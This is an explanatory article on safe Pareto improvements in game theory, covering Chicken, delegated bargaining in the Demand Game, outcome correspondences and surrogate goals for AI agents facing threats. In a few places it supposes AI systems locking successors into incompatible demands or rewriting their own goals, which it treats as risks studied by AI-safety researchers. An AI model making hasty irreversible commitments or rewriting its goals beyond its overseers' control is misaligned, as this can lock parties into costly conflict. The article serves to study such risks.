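# Safe Pareto Improvements: Changing a Bargaining Game So That Every Party Does at Least as Well

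## What goes wrong in bargaining, and what would a safe Pareto improvement change?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to a game, or to how the parties play it, that leaves every party at least as well off and sometimes makes a party better off, whatever they would have done without the change. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. It applies naturally to bargaining that can end in damage to everyone, such as a war over territory, a long strike, or a threat that is carried out. The parties often cannot agree on who should give way. In the simplest cases, an SPI leaves that disagreement unresolved and changes only what happens when nobody gives way. Researchers developed the idea mainly with conflicts between advanced AI systems in mind, but the basic theory applies equally to states,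 firms and people.

### A game of Chicken

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and payoffs. An outcome is a combination of one action from each player. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can Dare (drive on) or Swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version they call Symmetric Chicken. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff, and the second is Player 2's.

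| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if no player does worse in it, and a strict one if some player also does better. Each of the other three outcomes is a strict Pareto improvement on the crash. An outcome is efficient if the game contains no strict Pareto improvement on it. Those three are all efficient because the payoffs in each total 6, so whatever one player gains by moving between them, the other loses. Both drivers therefore want to avoid the crash, but they disagree about which outcome should replace it.

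We can sometimes predict what players will do from dominance alone. An action strictly dominates another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the others do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting therefore yields 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 rather than 1 if the other player defects. It strictly dominates cooperating, so almost everyone expects two self-interested players to defect. Chicken has no dominant action, because daring yields 5 rather than 3 if the other driver swerves, but −9 rather than 1 if the other driver dares.

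A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is an equilibrium for Player 1 to Dare and Player 2 to Swerve, because Player 1 would drop from 5 to 3 by swerving and Player 2 would drop from 1 to −9 by daring. The same is true with the roles reversed. The other two outcomes are not equilibria, because when both Swerve, either player could get 5 instead of 3 by daring, and when both Dare, either could get 1 instead of −9 by swerving.

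There is also a third equilibrium, in which the players randomise. Suppose Player 2 Dares with probability q. Player 1 then expects:

- from Dare, −9q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 14q
- from Swerve, 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

A player is willing to randomise only between actions with the same expected payoff. Setting the two expressions equal gives 12q = 2, so q = 1/6. By symmetry, each player Dares with probability 1/6 and has an expected payoff of 3 − 2/6 = 8/3. They crash with probability 1/36, which accounts for the whole gap between their joint expected payoff of 16/3 and the 6 they could have had.

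So the game has three equilibria, and game theorists have no accepted method for telling which one the players will reach. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) describe choosing among equilibria as "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". In their 2021 paper, they argue that two common answers, symmetry and focal points, don't settle the question in general. Symmetry favors the random equilibrium, because it is the only one that treats players in identical positions identically, but real games need not be symmetric. Focal points are features such as custom or precedent that make one equilibrium stand out. Even if some games have such an obvious candidate, in many others it remains unclear which equilibrium the players should choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer also suppose that the parties may be unable or unwilling to put probabilities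 on the outcome, a condition that economists call Knightian uncertainty.

The players may also fail to reach any equilibrium. If each aims for the equilibrium in which the other swerves, both Dare and crash, even though Daring would have made sense for either player if the other had swerved.

### Two ways to end up in the crash

Commitments can lead to the crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other a choice between 1 and −9, and so gets 5. But both drivers can do this. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems), describes a similar case with two AIs. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource, but the other can verify this only after a delay. If both lock in their demands during that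 delay, the demands add up to 120 percent and neither successor can back down.

DiGiovanni thinks that conditional commitments might not solve the problem. Suppose an AI demands 60 percent unless it learns that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. If others know that it will back down in that case, they have a reason to make high demands. An AI that foresees this may stick with the unconditional demand.

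This failure can happen even if both parties know every payoff. The other main cause is private information, which can lead to failure without any commitments. Suppose a few drivers have armoured trucks, so that a collision is worth 2 to them instead of −9, and nobody can tell from outside which trucks are armoured. For an armoured driver, Dare strictly dominates Swerve, since it gives 5 rather than 3 if the other driver swerves and 2 rather than 1 if the other driver dares. An ordinary driver who knew the other truck was armoured would swerve and get 1. But this gives ordinary drivers a reason to pretend their trucks are armoured too, so a driver's claim to have an armoured truck proves nothing. Suppose an ordinary driver expects other ordinary drivers to swerve and thinks a fraction p of the trucks are armoured. Daring is then worth 5 − 14p and swerving 3 − 2p, the same two expressions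 as before, so daring is better if fewer than one truck in six is armoured. In that case the driver dares, and crashes whenever the other truck is armoured.

The same pattern applies to a union that knows how long its members can go without pay, or a state that knows how much it would endure in a war. A party gets better terms if others believe that it can hold out for a long time or can't pay much. Every party therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the others know this, so sometimes a party can convince them of its endurance only by going through the strike or the war.

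### Why the parties cannot simply agree on an outcome

Suppose a court would enforce any contract that the players sign beforehand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both would sign a contract to cooperate, because they know that they will get 3 with it and 2 without it. In Chicken, the natural offer is a coin toss to decide who Dares and who Swerves, which is worth 3 to each player. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) observe that whether this is a good deal depends on what each player expects without it. A player who expects the other to Swerve expects to get 5, and so turns down the coin toss.

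A little overconfidence is enough for this to happen. A player who plans to Dare and puts the chance of a collision at p expects 5 − 14p, which is more than 3 for any p below one in seven. If both players put p at one in ten, each expects 3.6 from playing on, for a total of 7.2. No outcome of the game, or lottery over outcomes, is worth more than 6 to the pair, so no contract exists that both would sign. Since both plan to Dare, each gets −9.

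The players don't even need to hold such beliefs. Saying that you expect the other side to swerve signals that you intend to Dare, so a player has reason to say it whether or not it is true, and accepting the coin toss would reveal the bluff. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries that dispute a sea passage newly opened by melting ice. Each country believes it will probably get a payoff near 5, or wants others to think it believes so, but no joint plan gives the two countries more than 7 in total.

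Economists have an older answer to such disputes, which is to agree on a standard of fair division and apply it. Under one of the two best-known standards, which John Nash proposed in 1950, the parties choose the outcome with the largest product of gains, where a party's gain is what it gets beyond its payoff if talks fail. Under the other, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, they choose the efficient outcome that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

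Both standards take as given the payoffs that follow if talks fail. In Symmetric Chicken, if failure means the crash, both give each player 3. But a player who expects to collect 5 without a deal will not accept the crash as the baseline for measuring gains. The two standards can also give different answers. Suppose A and B are dividing ten units. A can use all ten but B can use only five, each useful unit is worth 1, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's product is largest when each gets 5. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives A 6⅔ and B 3⅓, which is two thirds of the most each could get. A will find the second rule fairer and B the first, so they will have to bargain over which standard to use. Greater intelligence does not obviously help, and DiGiovanni thinks that even advanced AIs might fail to converge on a particular split.

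An SPI does without the standard. The parties compare each way in which their dispute could have ended with its replacement, and they need only see that the replacement is no worse for anyone. (Where several SPIs are available and favour different parties, some of the old problem can return, as the SPI selection problem.)

### Cheaper failure, same bargaining

DiGiovanni's informal recipe is to make conflict less harmful and to commit to bargaining as though it were still as harmful as before. The commitment matters as much as the reduction in harm, as a small calculation shows.

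Suppose someone pads the cars in Symmetric Chicken, so that a collision gives each driver −2 instead of −9, and nothing else changes. Dare is now worth 5 − 7q, and Swerve is still worth 3 − 2q. In the random equilibrium, each driver now Dares with probability 2/5 instead of 1/6. The chance of a crash rises from under 3 percent to 16 percent, and each driver's expected payoff falls from about 2.67 to 2.2. The padding is not an SPI, because although it makes every outcome at least as good for both drivers, it also leads them to Dare more often, which leaves both worse off on average.

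Compare a change that Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct for a variant of the game. In this variant Player 2 has one extra action, which is strictly dominated and which Player 2 would therefore never choose unprompted, but which raises the joint payoff to 8 when Player 2 does choose it. With a binding agreement to use that action in some cases, and payments between the players, they can replace the original payoffs with these:

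| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

The collision again gives each driver −2. But now Dare is worth 5 − 7q and Swerve 4 − q, and the two are equal at q = 1/6, exactly as in the original game. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Each of the four outcomes is at least as good for both drivers as the matching outcome in the original game, and nobody had to say who would swerve. The extra value has to come from outside symmetric Chicken, because three of that game's four outcomes already reach the highest available total.

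Other SPIs leave most of the game unchanged and alter what happens when bargaining fails. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, the parties bargain as planned, but if bargaining breaks down, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In another, an agent adopts a surrogate goal, which is an added goal meant to be the target of threats in place of what the agent's maker values. In both cases, each side's demands are supposed to stay the same. That is a large part of the appeal for DiGiovanni, because raising demands would make clashes more likely and lowering them would leave the scheme's users open to exploitation.

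The padded cars illustrate a weakness in this reasoning. If parties know early on that failure will do little harm, they may choose higher demands before the SPI takes effect. DiGiovanni sets this possibility aside when stating the advantage and treats it as a separate problem.

DiGiovanni mentions single combat and counting coup as historical precedents, but warns of important disanalogies. In single combat, two armies each put forward a champion and agree to abide by the result. In counting coup, a practice among Plains nations of North America, a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away, with no need to kill him. Both could take the place of a deadlier fight, but neither is a clean example of an SPI. The weaker army may have the better swordsman, in which case the stronger army can do worse by the duel than by fighting, and its soldiers have an obvious reason to fight anyway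 once their champion is dead. Counting coup brought a warrior prestige more than it settled disputes, and it went on alongside ordinary killing. The result of a simulated war would have to follow the real balance of strength closely enough that neither side would rather have fought, and something would have to hold the loser to it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea began as a way for a single agent to protect itself from threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces it to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did at the Center in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goal". In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests a human analogue in the anger people feel when someone burns a flag or a holy book, where an attack on the symbol stands in for an attack on the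 country or the religion. He calls this reading debatable, since presumably nobody chose to feel that way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently reached a similar idea from a different concern. In *hyperexistential separation*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that the design of a powerful AI should be far from any design that could cause a fate worse than death. A system that contains an exact statement of human values fails this test because a small change could turn it into one that pursues the opposite. According to Baumann, Yudkowsky considered a surrogate goal as a patch for this problem but rejected it because an agent with the patch would have reason to rewrite its goals again. Baumann thinks a commitment against further rewriting might address this objection.

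Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer then formalized the proposal using game theory. A short version of their paper appeared at a 2021 conference on autonomous agents, and the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* published the full version, *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, in October 2022. Threats are only one of the paper's applications. Its opening example is about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts but whose choices it cannot predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the countries can change the commissions' instructions so that both are certain to do at least as well as if they had simply told the commissions to do their best. The name "safe Pareto improvement" comes from this question. They insist on certainty because a country that cannot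 put odds on what its commission will do has little use for a change that is only better on average.

Researchers have since looked for SPIs that need weaker powers of commitment, and have studied when self-interested parties would agree to one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda covers the practical side. DiGiovanni expects that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without prompting, so the agenda focuses on the remaining chance that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will make a hasty commitment that rules SPIs out.

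## How is the guarantee stated and proved?

To promise that a change helps everyone whatever they would otherwise have done, we need a way to refer to that behavior without predicting it. Oesterheld and Conitzer do this by supposing that each party hands the game to a delegate. In their story of Aliceland and Bobbesia, the delegates are the two countries' commissions, led by Alice and Bob.

### The delegation model

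By default, each country tells its delegate to play the original game, G, as well as possible. The countries can instead agree to forbid some of the actions in G, to give the delegates payoffs that differ from the countries' own, or both. For instance, a contract could pay Alice and Bob according to a different payoff table. The countries choose this new game, G′, but the delegates decide how to play it.

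Let Π be the function that takes any game and returns the outcome the delegates would reach in it. Nobody needs to know what Π is. If u stands for the countries' own payoffs, then G′ is an SPI on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every country, with certainty.

Both sides of this inequality use the countries' own payoffs. The payoffs in the delegates' contracts matter only because they affect what the delegates do. An SPI is strict if there is also a positive probability that some country does better.

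Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that instructions are public and binding, so one country can make its instructions depend on the other's. They also assume that the delegates play the game once and in the usual way, without making further commitments or appointing delegates of their own.

### The Demand Game

Each country can Refrain from claiming the desert or Demand it, and can do either with its Military or with only its Leader. The four actions are therefore RM, DM, RL and DL. Aliceland picks the row and gets the first payoff in each cell.

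| | RM | DM | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each military action strictly dominates each unarmed action. Removing the unarmed actions leaves the top left quarter of the table, which has the structure of Chicken. If both countries demand the desert, they go to war and each loses 3.

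Under the proposed SPI, the countries forbid their delegates to raise a military, and tell them to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as though it were as bad as war. The delegates therefore play this game:

| | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|
| **RL** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

The false −3 is essential because it gives each delegate the same reason to hold back that the prospect of war would have given it. If the delegates had the countries' true payoffs, DL would strictly dominate RL, since it yields 1 rather than 0 against a demand and 2 rather than 1 otherwise. Both delegates would then demand and each country would get 1, which is a loss for a country whose delegate would have won the desert by default, for a payoff of 2.

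The proof has three steps. First, the delegates never choose DL or RL in the original game, so they play it just as they would play the smaller game that contains only DM and RM. Second, the new game is the same as that smaller game, except that DM is renamed DL and RM is renamed RL, so we can expect the delegates to demand in one exactly when they would have demanded in the other. Third, we compare what the countries get.

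| Default outcome | Countries get | New outcome | Countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | −3, −3 | DL, DL | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 |

No country does worse in any row, and both gain 4 if they would have gone to war.

No row makes either country worse off, so neither needs to know how likely each row is. The probabilities affect only the size of the benefit. Suppose the delegates would play the symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands with probability 1/4. War then has a probability of 1/16, and the SPI raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. If Bobbesia was certain to back down anyway, the SPI changes nothing. Even two overconfident countries that each expect to get 2 can accept the change, although both would reject a coin toss for the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) describe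 this reasoning as an application of dominance in decision theory. The countries are choosing between two games without knowing how the delegates will play, and one game is at least as good as the other under every possibility they take seriously.

Neither country can safely do this alone. If Aliceland disarmed Alice unconditionally, Bob could play DM, which would give Bobbesia 5 and Aliceland −5. So each country tells its delegate to play the new game if the other country has given the matching instruction, and otherwise to play DM. If a country refuses to match, the other country's delegate plays DM, and the refusing country can get at most 0, by playing RM. Every outcome of the new game is worth at least 0 to both countries, so neither gains by refusing. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that parties can support any SPI with conditional instructions that form a Nash equilibrium,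 provided that the default gives each party on average at least what it could secure against opponents trying to minimize its payoff.

### Outcome correspondence and the two assumptions

The middle step of the proof needed a claim about how play in one game relates to play in another, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call an outcome correspondence. Let Φ assign to each outcome a of G a set Φ(a) of outcomes of G′. The two games correspond under Φ, written G ∼Φ G′, if Π(G′) is certain to lie in Φ(Π(G)). If Φ(a) contains a single outcome, we can predict the result in G′ exactly when we know that G would end in a. If Φ(a) contains every outcome of G′, we learn nothing about the result in G′. If Φ(a) is empty, the delegates never reach a in G.

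We can reverse a correspondence, and we can chain one from G to G′ with another from G′ to G″. The proof for the Demand Game chained two correspondences, one from the full game to its military quarter and one from there to the unarmed game.

G′ is an SPI on G if and only if the games correspond under some Φ such that, for every outcome a of G, every outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good for every party as a. If there is such a Φ, the result in G′ is always at least as good for every party as the result in G. Conversely, if G′ is an SPI, we can let Φ(a) be the set of all outcomes of G′ that are at least as good for every party as a. Whenever a is the result in G, the result in G′ must lie in that set. The hard part of establishing an SPI is therefore deciding which correspondences to believe.

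Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about this:

- **Dominance.** If an action is strictly dominated, the delegates do not play it, and they play the game without that action exactly as they play the game with it.
- **Isomorphism.** If two games are isomorphic and neither contains a strictly dominated action, then some isomorphism between them carries the outcome of one to the outcome of the other.

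An isomorphism renames each player's actions one for one and turns each of player i's payoffs v into mᵢv + bᵢ, where mᵢ is positive and both mᵢ and bᵢ are the same for every outcome of the game. This rescaling makes no difference in standard theory, because it never changes which of two gambles a player prefers. In the Demand Game, every mᵢ is 1 and every bᵢ is 0.

The dominance assumption is limited to strict dominance because the corresponding assumption for weak dominance would contradict itself. One action weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, and removing weakly dominated actions in different orders can leave different games. With strict dominance, removing one action can make another strictly dominated, so we may need to repeat the removal many times, but we end with the same reduced game whatever order we choose.

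The isomorphism assumption requires only that *some* isomorphism carries one outcome to the other, because play can't always follow every isomorphism. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, for example, renaming Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock gives the same game back. If play had to follow every isomorphism, delegates who play Rock would also have to play Paper. Under the weaker assumption, we don't know which isomorphism the delegates follow, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this doesn't affect whether there is an SPI. If one isomorphism between two games makes every outcome at least as good for everyone, every isomorphism between them does.

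These assumptions require very little skill of the delegates. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this by imagining delegates who play from a book. Each page describes one game with no strictly dominated actions and recommends an action to each player. No two pages describe isomorphic games. To play a game, the delegates remove its dominated actions, find the page that matches what is left, and translate the recommendation back. Such delegates satisfy both assumptions whatever the book recommends, even if following it leads both countries to war, because they play games with the same structure in the same way.

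### The two kinds of SPI

How many kinds of SPI can these assumptions yield? Sauerberg and Oesterheld show, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, that there are only two. They count only strict SPIs. Under the two assumptions, G′ is such an SPI on G if and only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

1. There is an isomorphism from the reduced version of G to the reduced version of G′ that makes no outcome worse for anyone and makes some outcome better for someone.
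2. Every outcome of the reduced G′ is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of the reduced G, and the reduced G has at least one outcome on which every outcome of the reduced G′ is a strict Pareto improvement.

An SPI that meets the first condition is called an isomorphism SPI, and one that meets the second is called a simple SPI. The Demand Game has an isomorphism SPI. A ban on defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple SPI, because each player is certain to get 2 without the ban and 3 with it. Simple SPIs need only the dominance assumption.

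The imaginary book helps explain why there is no third kind. If two reduced games are not isomorphic, they are on different pages, and we can't infer the recommendation on one page from the recommendation on the other. Any outcome of the old game could then be paired with any outcome of the new one, so we can be certain of an improvement only if every new outcome is at least as good as every old one. If the reduced games are isomorphic, they share a page, and we need only check that each new outcome is at least as good as the old outcome it matches.

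We can use this result to test the padded cars of the previous section. The padding changed only the payoff for a crash, from −9 to −2. No rescaling can do this without also changing the payoffs of 1, 3 and 5, and swapping the names of the actions doesn't help, so the new game is not isomorphic to the old one. The padding is not a simple SPI either, because a padded crash is still worse than the other three outcomes of the original game. It should fail the test, since padding can lead the drivers to crash more often. The version that halves every payoff and adds 2.5 is an isomorphism SPI.

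### Where the assumptions can fail

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the dominance assumption becomes implausible if the delegates play repeatedly or can make commitments of their own. For example, two delegates who play the Demand Game every year might stay unarmed because each knows the other would rearm after any invasion. The unarmed actions would then be part of default play, so we couldn't delete them.

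The assumption can also fail if the delegates don't reason far enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a Temptation Game, which we can read as a story about a shared resource. Player 1 can Steal from it or Refrain, and Player 2 can Control access or leave it Free.

| | Control | Free |
|---|---|---|
| **Steal** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Steal strictly dominates Refrain. If Player 2 realises this, it chooses Control, and Player 1 gets 1 while Player 2 gets 2. If Player 1 binds its delegate to Refrain, Player 2 does best with Free, and both get 4. This is a simple SPI under the dominance assumption. But if Player 2's delegate ignores Player 1's incentives and treats Steal and Refrain as equally likely, it expects 1 from Control and 2.5 from Free. It therefore chooses Free by default, and Player 1 gets 5 by stealing. Committing to Refrain would then reduce Player 1's payoff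 from 5 to 4, so the commitment is safe for Player 1 only if Player 2's delegate takes Player 1's incentives into account.

Limited reasoning can also make the isomorphism assumption fail. People tend to make more mistakes when less is at stake. Delegates who do the same would play more erratically in the version of Chicken with halved payoffs than in the original, even though perfectly rational delegates would treat the two games the same. Delegates may also treat losses differently from gains, in which case adding a constant that turns a loss into a gain could change what they do. An SPI that copies the original payoffs exactly, as in the Demand Game, avoids both problems.

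People may play two games with the same payoffs differently if the names of the actions matter. Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea of focal points, asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, and most of them named heads. If the same people chose between two options without such associations, they might match only half the time. The payoffs in the two games are identical, so under the isomorphism assumption people who match in one must also match in the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects play should count as part of the description of the game. The assumption then either doesn't apply, or applies only if the parties carry the context over into the new game. For their theorems, they assume there is no such context.

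This is a strong assumption about a real dispute. A commission that thinks it shameful to invade a neighbour may refrain in the military game but still send its leader to claim the desert. The payoffs could include this shame, but then the countries would have to know how strongly their delegates feel it to set the new game's payoffs correctly. A country that delegates because it can't predict its commission may not know this.

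The delegates may also know that their new payoffs are artificial. Alice's contract treats a clash of unarmed demands as a loss of 3, but she may care about Aliceland, which actually gets 1. Suppose she gives weight w to the real payoff and 1 − w to the contract. A clash is then worth −3 + 4w to her, and nothing else changes, because the contract matches the real payoffs in the other three outcomes. If she expects Bob to demand with probability q, she compares

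- Demand: q(−3 + 4w) + 2(1 − q)
- Refrain: 1 − q

Demanding is better when 4(1 − w)q is less than 1. If she follows her contract completely, she demands when q is below 1/4. If she gives the two payoffs equal weight, she demands when q is below 1/2. If w is above 3/4, she demands regardless of what she expects Bob to do. If the same is true of Bob, both demand and each country gets 1. A country that would have got 2 by default is then worse off.

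It may be hard to rule this out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that to show a delegate really follows its new payoffs, one seems to need to see clearly how it makes decisions. They think this isn't feasible when the decisions are made in the minds of people with a stake in the result.

If the assumptions fail, the altered Demand Game still offers a good deal of protection. As long as the delegates obey the ban on militaries, there is no war and neither country gets less than 0. But the countries lose the guarantee that each does at least as well as it would have done by default. A country could fall from 2 to 0 if its delegate would have demanded in the original game but refrains in the new one while the other country's delegate demands. The altered game of Chicken offers less protection, because the drivers can still crash, and a crash is still worse for both than any of the other outcomes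 of the original game.

The certainty in the definition depends on the assumptions, and a party that doubts them has to estimate probabilities, though the estimates can be rough. Suppose a country thinks there is a 10 percent chance that play in the new game is unrelated to play in the old one. If it is unrelated, the country loses at most 2, which adds at most 0.2 to its expected loss. If play does correspond (a 90 percent chance), the country gains 4 whenever the default would have been war. On average, the country then gains from the SPI if the chance of war is above about 6 percent. A country that thinks war is less likely than that, and expects to win the desert, might reasonably refuse.

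### A definition without delegates

An SPI need not involve delegates. In DiGiovanni's informal definition, any change to how the parties bargain can qualify. We can make this precise by treating each strategy as a program, which is a commitment that can depend on the other parties' commitments, modelled as code that reads their code. Let p be a list with one program for each party, and let f be a rule that turns any such list into a new one. If Uᵢ(p) is party i's payoff when the parties run p, then f is an SPI on a set P of such lists if

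Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p in P.

The delegation model is a special case. For each possible Π, let p be the pair of programs that tell the delegates to play G according to Π. The rule f changes one instruction so that the same delegates play G′ instead. P contains the programs for every Π that satisfies the dominance and isomorphism assumptions. The inequality then becomes the earlier definition, with "for every p in P" in place of "with certainty".

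Stated this way, the two assumptions limit which strategies the guarantee covers. If P also included two delegates who would reach (DM, RM) in the Demand Game by default but (RL, DL) under the new instructions, Aliceland's payoff would fall from 2 to 0, and f would no longer be an SPI.

The broader definition also allows changes that don't rely on the delegates playing similar games alike. For example, f could run the original programs p to find out what they would do and, if they would go to war, make both countries send unarmed leaders instead. This f is an improvement for every p, however the delegates respond to labels or to the size of their payoffs, because it starts from the default outcome. DiGiovanni's simulated war works roughly this way. This approach requires the parties to be able to establish what p would have done and to trust each other to carry out the substitute.

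Both definitions take the default p as given. The inequality doesn't rule out that a party that knows f will be applied might write a more demanding p, and it doesn't establish whether p is a fair standard of comparison.

### Inferring SPIs from other assumptions

We might hold other beliefs about how people play games besides the dominance and isomorphism assumptions. In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer allow any set of assumed correspondences and ask what follows from it. They use a tool from computer science called a binary constraint structure, which consists of variables, a finite list of possible values for each, and constraints that each specify which values of two variables can go together. Here the variables are games, the values are their outcomes, and the constraints are the assumed correspondences. An assignment gives each game one outcome, and it satisfies the structure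 if it meets every constraint.

One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good in every assignment that satisfies the structure. If "at least as good" means at least as good for every player, the improvement is an SPI. The comparison can also use the preferences of one player, or of an outsider who chooses which game the others will play. For example, a regulator could in principle compare two sets of auction rules this way without predicting which equilibrium the bidders will reach under either.

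New assumptions can produce SPIs that are neither simple nor based on an isomorphism. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two versions of the Stag Hunt, in which both players do best if both choose High, but Low is less risky. The first payoff in each pair is Player 1's.

| Outcome | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| High, High | 8, 8 | 9, 8 |
| High, Low | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Low, High | 4, 0 | 4, 1 |
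| Low, Low | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

Each difference between A and B makes High more attractive compared with Low, so it is plausible that a player who would choose High in A would also choose High in B, while one who would choose Low in A might choose either. This alone does not make B an SPI on A, because players who would both choose Low in A might end up with High, Low in B and get only 1 and 3. B is an SPI on A if we also assume that the players always reach an equilibrium in which neither randomises. Each game has two such equilibria, High, High and Low, Low. Players who would reach High, High in A also reach it in B, and get 9 and 8 instead of 8 and 8. Players who would reach Low, Low in A get either the same 7 and 7 in B or 9 and 8. This result holds even though the two games are not isomorphic and B's worse equilibrium is worse than A's better one.

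The conclusion depends on the assumption about equilibrium, which Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves find questionable in games with more than one equilibrium. But the example shows how the framework could handle the objection about focal points. If we know how context affects play in two games, we can add that knowledge as another constraint and work out what follows.

To work out the consequences, Oesterheld and Conitzer use the rules for reversing and chaining correspondences, and add one that their earlier paper omitted. If one correspondence limits the result of a game to a or b and another limits it to b or c, the result must be b. These rules can still miss some consequences. Suppose four games can each end in red, green or blue, and no two end in the same colour. This is impossible with only three colours. But the rules involve at most three games at a time, and any three games can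 have different colours, so applying them never reveals the contradiction. Oesterheld and Conitzer adapt this example to show that the rules can also miss an SPI when the assumptions are consistent. In general, it is computationally hard to decide whether one game is a safe improvement on another, so the problem is not limited to these rules.

They also show that the rules find every SPI that follows from the assumptions when the constraints are max-closed. Constraints are max-closed if we can rank the outcomes within each game so that, whenever a constraint allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. This ranking need not match anyone's preferences. The dominance and isomorphism assumptions meet this condition, as do the two used for Stag Hunt. The result also holds for infinitely many games, which matters for delegation because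 countries could write an unlimited number of different payoffs into their delegates' contracts.

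## How does a surrogate goal redirect a threat?

In the Demand Game, both countries had to change their delegates' instructions. A surrogate goal is a change that one party can make alone to an agent it expects others to threaten. It suits threats made only as leverage, where the threatener would rather not spend resources causing damage.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives a simple example. A business owner leaves some decisions to an AI agent. A rival demands that the business leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about it if it stays. If the agent refuses and the rival runs the ads, the rival loses $100 and the business loses customers, so both are worse off than if the rival had never made the threat.

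Suppose the owner expects such threats and gives the agent an extra goal of stopping people from burning money. The owner doesn't care whether the rival burns money, but the agent now minds $100 being burned exactly as much as $100 of negative ads, so it gives in to either threat equally often. The rival can therefore threaten to burn $100 and have the same chance of winning the market. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival still loses $100, but the business is unharmed.

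The owner can still lose the market. Baumann presents surrogate goals as a solution only to the damage from threats that someone carries out, and thinks parties can combine them with other defences.

As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a surrogate goal does no harm to the threatener and doesn't require the owner to estimate what the threatener could have got by making threats. The owner could instead commit the agent never to give in, but that would hurt the rival, who would lose any chance of winning the market. The owner could also pay the rival to stay away, but would then need the estimate.

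### Why the threatener switches

If the agent minds both outcomes equally, the rival has no reason to prefer one threat to the other and may go on threatening to run ads. DiGiovanni deals with this by making the surrogate threat slightly more effective for its cost. Call a threat against what the party really values an original threat. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. Let P_O(c) and P_S(c) be the probabilities that the target gives in to an original threat and to a surrogate threat, where c is the threatener's cost of carrying it out. Then

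P_S(c) = P_O(αc).

With α = 1.05, a threat to burn $100 is as effective as a threat to run $105 of ads. Suppose those ads would do $300 of damage, and that giving in costs the business $80 and is worth $80 to the rival. Suppose also that the agent gives in 60 percent of the time, and that the rival always carries out the threat if the agent refuses. (The agent might sometimes refuse because it doubts that the rival is serious, or because it wants to discourage future threats.)

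| | Threat to run $105 of ads | Threat to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in (60%)** | rival +80, business −80 | rival +80, business −80 |
| **Agent refuses (40%)** | rival −105, business −300 | rival −100, business 0 |
| **Average** | rival +6, business −168 | rival +8, business −48 |

The rival does better by switching, because the chance of success is the same and failure costs $5 less. On average, the switch makes the rival $2 better off and the business $120 better off.

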